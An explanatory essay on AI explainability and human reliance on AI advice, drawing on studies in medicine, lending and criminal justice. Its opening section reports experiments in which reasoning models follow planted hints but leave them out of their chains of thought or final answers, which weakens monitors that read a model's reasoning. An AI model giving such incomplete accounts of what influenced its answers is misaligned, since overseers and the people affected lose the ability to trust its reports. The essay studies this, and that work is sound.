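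Researchers can test a model's explanation by planting a reason for its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably swayed it, and they can check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still leave out what influenced the answer. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

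Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, released up to early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it before. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, with rates ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

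How often models disclosed using a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They disclosed using an answer key that someone had supposedly obtained without permission 79% of the time, but disclosed following their own supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time. If a bank has a model review its own previous assessment of an applicant, the model's explanation might not mention that the earlier assessment influenced the result.

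The higher numbers may reflect differences in method rather than models becoming more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 75%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been a different version, and the judge may have used a broader standard. A second way of judging the same chains raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for hints about the professor from 54% to 97%. Some models may also have switched answers by accident, which would make them look less candid than they were. The experiments therefore support the claim that omissions are common more strongly than they support any exact rate.

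In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87% of their chains of thought but only 29% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its final answers. Young sees this as systematic suppression. A simpler reading is that the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, not to explain it. In either case, a customer who sees only the final answer would usually not learn what influenced it.

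A chain of thought that mentions a hint gives a monitor useful evidence, which fits OpenAI's finding that monitors do much better when they can read the reasoning. But something may have influenced the model even if its chain of thought mentions no hint.

### Finding bugs

Defenders of added explanations reply that developers use them mainly to find bugs, and that an imperfect explanation is good enough for that. If LIME indicates that a classifier relies on an odd word, the developer can delete the word, retrain the classifier and test it again. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time, but it doesn't cause anyone to be refused a loan.

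The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the headers and had nothing to do with religion. On new web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the old posts (89%) and higher on the new pages (69%). Ribeiro and colleagues showed explanations from both versions to online workers with no training in machine learning, and most picked the version that did better on the new pages. Other workers used the explanations to choose words to delete, and after about 11 minutes the retrained classifier did much better on the new pages.

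"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. But the explanations almost certainly helped, since they highlighted the snow.

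Ribeiro and colleagues are less convincing about another image, of an acoustic guitar that a network mistook for an electric one. LIME showed that the network had relied on the fretboard, and they say that this increases trust in it because the mistake was reasonable. The chest X-ray results suggest more caution. Developers can test the specific problem that an alarming explanation points to, but a reassuring explanation gives them a reason to stop looking.

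It is also unclear how far developers limit their use of explanations to debugging. Few practitioners in the study by Habiba and colleagues saw explainability as a debugging tool, and the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed also used it to explain models to customers and managers. If an explanation contains an error that a developer would catch by retraining the model, a customer can still receive that explanation as the official reason for a decision.

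An earlier study by Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists can over-trust explanation tools even when debugging. As Krishna and colleagues summarise it, the data scientists did not understand the tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models.

Krishna and colleagues later showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 20 of whom had used such tools in their work, and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When one of the two explanations came from the study's version of SHAP, people chose it about two-thirds of the time. Picking a favourite method includes no check on the choice. The online workers who cleaned up the newsgroup classifier had less training than these participants, but Ribeiro and colleagues checked the workers' choices by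 retraining the classifier and testing it on new pages.

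## Do explanations help users catch a system's mistakes?

Explanations tend to make people more willing to follow a system, but there is much less evidence that they help people notice when it is wrong. Following the system more often can still reduce mistakes, because users often overrule an accurate system when it is right. A team considering giving up accuracy for explainability therefore needs to know how its users treat both correct and wrong outputs.

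### When a less accurate model leaves fewer mistakes

Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. Its user catches and corrects a share c of the wrong outputs, but also wrongly overturns a share w of the correct ones. The share of cases that end in a mistake is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term counts the model's errors that the user accepts, and the second counts errors the user adds. The table applies the formula to an invented lender with 10,000 applications and w fixed at 1%.

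| Model | Model's errors | Share caught | Errors let through | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 800 | 15% | 680 | 92 | 772 |
| Interpretable model, alert users | 900 | 30% | 630 | 91 | 721 |
| Interpretable model, complacent users | 900 | 10% | 810 | 91 | 901 |

The interpretable model makes 100 more errors than the black box, but if its users catch 30% of its errors, 51 fewer remain than with the black box. The two models leave the same number of errors when users of the interpretable one catch about 24% of its errors. If its explanations make users complacent, 901 errors remain, one more than if nobody had reviewed its outputs.

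A small change in w, the share of correct outputs that users wrongly overturn, can matter more than a large change in c, the share of errors they catch. The interpretable model is right about ten times as often as it is wrong, so overturning one more percentage point of its correct outputs adds 91 mistakes. Users would have to catch about ten more percentage points of its errors to make up for that. Human review reduces mistakes only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w, where e is the model's error rate. For the black box, which has 8% errors, c has to be more than 11.5 times w.

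The formula gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the 10,000 cases are skin examinations, and the 772 mistakes left by the black box include 100 missed cancers, while the 721 left by the interpretable model include 150. The interpretable model leaves 101 fewer false alarms but 50 more missed cancers. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the black box's mistakes are equivalent to 1,672 false alarms and the interpretable model's to 2,071. The interpretable model is better only if a missed cancer is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

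### Early experiments

The first large experiments gave little reason to expect that explanations would help users catch many mistakes. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra detail overwhelmed them. The same year, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with people who were about as accurate as the AI. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), the explanations did not reliably improve the team's performance.

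Doctors did not do much better at catching mistakes. *Do as AI say* found that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a colleague. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased models for diagnosing patients with breathing failure. The models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding heatmaps to explain the models' predictions did not undo this harm.

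These experiments left open whether a better explanation would have helped. A language model can now write an argument for each case, which a reader may find easier to check than a heatmap or a list of weights. Newer experiments have tested such arguments, and many report separately how users respond to right and wrong outputs.

### Two tasks with opposite results

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations on visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each student answered ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers paid students for correct answers.

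In the visual puzzles, students chose the missing panel in a pattern from eight options. The 20 students who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly. In the LSAT experiment, 80 students saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three additions, including explanations that human experts had written for Bansal and colleagues' study.

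| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
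| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students with a written explanation corrected 13 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, and students with probabilities corrected 30 of 80, though the test across all four displays fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different systems (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a network trained on such puzzles), and one system's wrong answers may have been easier to spot. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the paper was first called "The Persuasion Paradox", and that an August 2026 revision dropped the word "persuasion" altogether.

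The students who saw probabilities also overturned more correct answers, 24.2% against 15.8%. If both groups kept these habits with a different AI, the group that saw probabilities would end up with fewer mistakes only if that AI were wrong in more than about 28% of cases. If it were wrong in 8% of cases, both groups would add far more mistakes than they corrected. People would probably second-guess a reliable system less often, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that the catch rate alone isn't enough to judge which display is better.

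On the LSAT, students who read the AI's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than the other groups did. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which got 60% right, but they still missed more than half of its errors. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored lower than they would have by copying all of them.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the format may partly explain the difference. A reader can compare a written argument about a passage with the passage itself, but has to translate a written argument about shapes back into a picture. They add that the two experiments also differed in the AI model and in how informative its probabilities were, so they cannot isolate the cause.

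In another experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation. A team that measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped, although accuracy did not improve.

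### More agreement without better judgment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a pattern that probably explains many of the conflicting results. Adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They made fewer mistakes overall, but the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. Telling people to trust the system a little more might have had the same effect.

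Agreeing with a system more often helps users only if the system is accurate and they are too sceptical of it. In an experiment with 6,400 decisions, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance was highest with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations and seemed to taper off as the wording became more forceful, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

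A study of real submissions to a social innovation contest run through MIT Solve had a similar result. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 submissions either alone, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that bare recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions, while rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions. The study counted a decision as correct if it matched the judgment of four human experts, so an evaluator persuaded by a rationale that was better than the experts' view would have been marked wrong.

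Changing the type of explanation may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared three types, including one that described the AI's uncertainty, and found no difference in over-reliance. Participants reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong and they most needed a warning (48.1% of cases) than when it was right (55.5%). Some did find errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence shown beside it.

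### Doctors and the public

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right on ten of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

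When the AI was right, its help raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanation and by 8.6 with only the prediction and confidence. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 without it. The AI was usually right, so people who read explanations gained more overall (7.7 points against 4.8), although overall results did not differ significantly between displays. On these figures, the explanation would give higher total accuracy unless the AI were wrong in more than about 42% of cases.

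But total accuracy is a poor measure for this task, because most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and a missed melanoma can kill. A developer who properly weighed missed melanomas against false alarms might well prefer a display with lower total accuracy. Xu and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

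Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians did best when they saw only the prediction and confidence, which raised their accuracy by 25.8 points. With a written explanation, it rose by 17.7 points, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions barely lowered their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers attribute this to expertise.

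That conclusion needs some care because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so a wrong prediction could not lower their accuracy much. Better evidence comes from a comparison with 320 medical students, who depended more on the AI in the same task. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account of the study from MIT, Xu argues that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion.

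Specialists may gain from an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short diagnosis, a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons. Radiologists with the step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those with the short diagnosis.

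In the paper, radiologists accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with a step-by-step explanation, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of those in the short output. They followed between 90.8% and 94.0% of the correct diagnoses with the explanation, and between 81.2% and 90.1% with the short output. So the explanation seems to have lowered w, the share of correct diagnoses they rejected, and left c, the share of wrong ones they caught, about the same. The paper nevertheless credits the step-by-step explanations with helping doctors find and correct errors.

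GPT-4 also made 16 correct diagnoses instead of 15 when asked to reason step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the explanation no longer had a significant advantage, though it did in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct. Radiologists over-relied most on the list of five diagnoses. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they accepted it between 63% and 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of five seems complete.

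*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) suggests that doctors reading brain scans lose more by rejecting good AI advice than by accepting bad advice. In the study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with both the prediction and marks on the scan. Participants were less likely to reject correct predictions when the scans were marked, especially on difficult scans that contained a bleed.

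*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct predictions with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For example, a reader who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with correct, annotated predictions. This increase includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it overstates the effect of the annotations alone.

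Rejecting good advice did more damage partly because users had more chances to do it. An AI that is right in 80% of cases gives users four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. In other clinical work, too, doctors often reject good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* tested more than 300 medical professionals on six diagnostic tasks, in which they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

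Averages can also hide differences between users. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but the sonographers varied in how they responded to its explanations. A study of ten people is too small to show which users an explanation will help.

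### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) pools earlier experiments to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction it accompanies. People performed better with an explained prediction than with no help, but only slightly better than with the prediction alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

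Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found similar figures of 0.64 and 0.23.

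Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation. The other meta-analysis found a small gain, but Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across experiments that may also have differed in the task, the participants or the strength of the AI. They call the result exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also measured the benefit against people working alone, so the smaller estimate is the better guide for a developer who already has a working model and needs to know what an explanation adds to its predictions.

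A developer cannot predict from either average what will happen with one product. Cohen and colleagues found opposite results on two tasks with similar students, and an average of the two results would not describe either one.

### When people check

Users catch a mistake only if they look for it, and looking takes effort. According to SmarterArticles, Vasconcelos and colleagues studied 731 people solving mazes with a simulated AI in 2023, and concluded that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* reports that over-reliance fell when the explanation was simpler than the task or when people earned money for correct answers, but not when the explanation was as complex as the task.

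An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than making the decision from scratch. Suppose an AI rejects a loan application because the applicant's debts are too high, and points to the line of the bank statement where it found a debt of 50,000. A loan officer can check that line in seconds and see that the figure is 5,000. If the AI instead lists 20 inputs with a weight for each, the officer would have to reassess the whole application to know whether the weights make sense, which most officers with a queue of applications won't do.

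Even quick checks usually add some time. In the brain scan trial, correct annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading time. Yesil suggests that readers spent the time they might have saved on verifying the marks. A business case based on users both checking an explained system's outputs and working faster probably counts the same time savings twice.

The user also needs some knowledge to check the explanation against. A doctor who saw that the pneumonia model counted asthma as protective would have recognised the danger, but a patient might have found it reassuring. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that a user may accept a wrong answer even when the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached it.

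A confidence score takes users less effort, but it helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people using the AI were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. On the LSAT questions, by contrast, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why its probabilities helped so little.

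Some errors never show up in a confidence score. A model trained on the pneumonia records could predict with high confidence that asthmatics were at low risk, and its score would look well calibrated in any test on the same records. Somebody has to see the reason for the prediction to catch that kind of error, but that person may be a developer who reads the model once before release rather than every doctor who uses it.

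### An explanation, a confidence score or neither

A developer can decide what to show users by considering which errors they could catch. If the system works from documents and its mistakes are misreadings or faulty arguments, an explanation that points to the relevant passage gives users something they can check quickly. If it classifies images for laypeople, a written explanation may mainly persuade them. A confidence score is probably safer in that case, provided the developer has tested that it drops when the system is wrong. The chest X-ray results from Chapagai and colleagues also favoured confidence over heatmaps.

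The developer can also show neither, and use the confidence score to decide who handles each case. Cohen and colleagues estimated how this would have worked on the visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer when its first choice was far more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this result from answers they had already collected, so a new group might do worse.

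Economists who studied radiologists reached a similar conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of their paper, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored how much it overlapped with what they already knew. The economists argue that unless someone can correct these habits, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this finding is exploratory, like their result on explanations.

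If users see the AI's output, the developer has to decide when to show it. Xu and colleagues recommend that users commit to an answer first. When physicians saw a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were fully deferential, meaning that they were right only where the AI was right, rose by 19 percentage points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, and each physician saw so few wrong predictions that some who were counted as deferential may just have found those cases hard. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped. Asking for the user's answer first protects independent judgment, but it may also make users cling to a wrong first idea.

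Published catch rates can't replace a test with the system's own users. That test needs more cases than many teams expect, because only the model's errors provide evidence about the catch rate. To have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 15% from the break-even rate of 24%, a team would need about 300 model errors for each version. Each display in the puzzle experiment had 80. If the model is wrong in 8% of cases, 300 errors means about 3,750 cases per version. The rate of wrong overturning is much easier to measure, since most cases provide evidence about it.

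A team can shorten the test by adding more cases that the model gets wrong, as the experiments did, with AIs that were wrong in roughly 17% to 40% of cases. But people who see an error in every third or fifth case have good reason to stay alert, while a loan officer who sees one in every twelve may stop looking. The catch rate from such a test is best treated as an upper estimate, and a team that chose the less accurate model because of it should keep measuring the rate after release.

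## What do explanations do for the people a system judges?

A loan officer who distrusts a system's output can overrule it, and a hospital that dislikes a system can buy another. Applicants and patients can rarely do either. They often don't know which system assessed them, or even that one did, but they bear the consequences of its mistakes.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things a person might want from an explanation of a decision about them: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. The most straightforward reason to contest a decision is that it relied on wrong data. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, and someone who doesn't know which of them mattered has to check them all. An applicant who learns that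 the lender refused her because of low income can check the income figure first.

How much an explanation helps her also depends on how the lender handles her objection. The system's reasons matter a great deal if the lender corrects the data and runs the system again, but hardly at all if a member of staff ignores the system and decides from scratch. If the refusal was correct, contesting it is probably a waste of effort, and she would do better to find out what to change before she reapplies.

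People may also want an explanation as a matter of respect, whether or not it helps them, though respect may require less. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a *Michigan Law Review* note about radiology, argues that patients have a right to know when an AI system took a meaningful part in their diagnosis, but it does not ask doctors to explain how the system works. On this view, a hospital could use a black box and still respect its patients, as long as it disclosed the system's role.

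### A small case

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the facts would have had to differ for the person to get another result. Suppose a lender calculates

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

and lends to anyone who scores at least 15. An applicant with an income of 40 and one missed payment scores 20 − 10 = 10, so the lender refuses her. The table shows what would have happened if her facts had been different, and what would happen if the lender later raised the bar to 18.

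| Applicant's facts | Score | Bar at 15 | Bar at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, one missed payment | 10 | Refused | Refused |
| Income 50, one missed payment | 15 | Accepted | Refused |
| Income 56, one missed payment | 18 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Income 40, no missed payment | 20 | Accepted | Accepted |

The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 50 would have been enough, or that a clean payment record would have been. She might be able to raise her income by a quarter, but a pensioner probably couldn't. She can't undo the missed payment, so the second statement helps her only if the record is wrong, in which case she knows what to dispute.

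Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as one that changes the facts as little as possible. But there is no neutral way to decide whether 10,000 more in income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. They therefore suggest that it will often be more useful to give people several counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change.

A change in one input can also affect another. Suppose the lender subtracts a further 4 points from anyone who has been in their current job for less than a year. If the applicant changes jobs to earn 50, she scores only 11, so she would need a new job that paid 58.

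Even if she gets a raise in her current job, the advice may be out of date by the time she reapplies. If the lender has raised the bar to 18, her income of 50 is no longer enough. Wachter and colleagues propose that lenders could keep using the old model for her, or promise by contract to lend to her if she meets the stated conditions within a set period. A lender that raised the bar because more borrowers were defaulting would have to make some loans it now considered too risky, so it would probably want a short period.

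### What a true counterfactual can leave out

The lender can produce these statements even with a black box, by changing the inputs, running it again and seeing whether the answer changes. This makes a counterfactual easier to verify than most post-hoc explanations, and unlike SHAP, it needs no reference group. But the lender has to search for suitable changes, which a developer quoted earlier called very expensive for a big model.

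A true counterfactual can leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose the lender required 18 points from women and 15 from men. It could correctly tell the woman in the example that an income of 56 would have been enough, but she would not learn that a man with the same record needed only 50. To discover this, someone would have to compare many applicants or run the model with only the applicant's sex changed, and she can't do either herself.

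Counterfactuals also describe what the model responds to, which may have nothing to do with why people repay loans. If a model gave points for having a landline, an applicant could install one and get a loan without becoming more likely to repay it. Lenders have some reason to withhold explanations that would mainly teach people to do this. That reason is much weaker for explanations about income and debts, which are hard to fake and affect repayment.

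### COMPAS, Apple Card and the Dutch benefits affair

In 2016, a parole board in New York turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation and a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case the following year. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but the company behind COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score. He won parole at a later hearing.

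Also in 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to his sentence, which a judge had imposed after considering a COMPAS score calculated with a secret formula. The court reasoned in part that Loomis could check whether the answers on his report were accurate. The Rodríguez case suggests that this offers little protection, because a prisoner can find a wrong answer and still be unable to persuade anyone that it matters. If the formula were published, he could recalculate the score himself.

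Complaints about the Apple Card began in November 2019, when Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, gave a man 20 times his wife's credit limit. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a representative reportedly told her, "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating." New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. Goldman Sachs could give the department its reasons, such as credit scores and debts, for the decisions people had complained about. The department still criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

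The bank had reasons, but the staff who spoke to customers couldn't give them. A prompt explanation might have satisfied some of the people who complained, especially those who assumed that a married couple would get the same limit. But it could not have shown whether the system was sexist, for the same reason that the woman in the lending example could not discover that men faced a lower bar. The regulator answered that question by comparing applicants.

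In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed these applications were not told why the model had given a high score. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer, and some received files with most of the text blacked out.

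In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised victims at least €30,000 each. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

Better explanations could have exposed the use of nationality sooner and told parents which document was missing. But many parents would still have lost their money. The tax authority demanded full repayment even for small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and the highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019. Until then, even parents who knew what their mistake was had nowhere to appeal for leniency.

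### What decision subjects say they want

Applicants seem to care a good deal about having someone to appeal to. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and seven decision subjects for *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024). Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services, and none had dealt with the systems the practitioners worked on.

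Three practitioners thought explaining a recommendation could increase trust, because it helps people judge the recommendation's quality. The decision subjects who discussed explanations were doubtful. Two found them too complex, and a third argued that if people had time to go through explanations, "they would have made the decision themselves in the first place". Practitioners also valued openness about how they prepared their data and built their systems, but no decision subject mentioned such openness in connection with trust.

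Several decision subjects wanted some influence over the result. The loan applicant wanted to negotiate and to point out things the system had overlooked. One job applicant felt "filtered out", and another wanted systems to be more tolerant of human error. Some also wanted to know who was responsible. One said employers should at least disclose that they use such a system, so that applicants don't lose their chance because they don't know how it works. Another distrusted decisions made jointly by a person and a machine, because nobody had defined which of them had priority.

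These interviews are weaker evidence against explanations than they may seem. Vereschak and colleagues asked about trust, and an applicant might find an explanation useful for correcting an error without trusting the system any more. The remark about having no time also seems to be about the staff who make decisions, and a rejected applicant may have plenty of time to read one page about why. A request to negotiate is also partly a request for reasons, since it is hard to argue with a decision without knowing its basis.

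Patients may want a different kind of explanation from doctors. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This fits with *Clinicians’ Voice* (Birbil, 2024), in which the clinicians interviewed tended to prefer scores showing the importance of each input over counterfactuals.

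Each group may prefer the explanations it can use. Counterfactuals also resemble how people ordinarily think. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) notes that children can reason about what might have been from around the age of two, although following a counterfactual explanation still takes effort.

The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its type. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems* found that explanations raised satisfaction mainly while the system was revising its diagnosis, when a patient has most reason to ask what is going on. Explanations given before or after that had little effect.

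Patients' satisfaction with an explanation is a poor measure of whether it helped them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues, describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis. These patients may have been very satisfied with the AI's explanation, but the doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk them out of the AI's answer.

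Patients also seem to want a person to remain in charge. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their care, as long as there is still human oversight.

### Fewer errors or more reasons

Someone who needs a correct diagnosis might gladly give up an explanation to get it. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, and met for five days. On the third and fourth days, witnesses presented four scenarios, and the jurors discussed each one in small groups before voting on it.

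The 36 jurors could choose a system that gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one that was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, or one that was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The table shows how they voted.

| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
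| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy because they doubted there was one best person for a job, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they thought explanations could help offenders change and help other people challenge biased decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances might go against people's preferences and interests.

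The medical votes are lopsided enough to take seriously, but the scenarios may have contributed to the imbalance. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were all people who would use the systems, not rejected applicants or defendants. One group remarked of the kidney system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That applies to patients who get a kidney, but those the system passes over are more likely to want a reason. Even in that scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for an individual to get an explanation.

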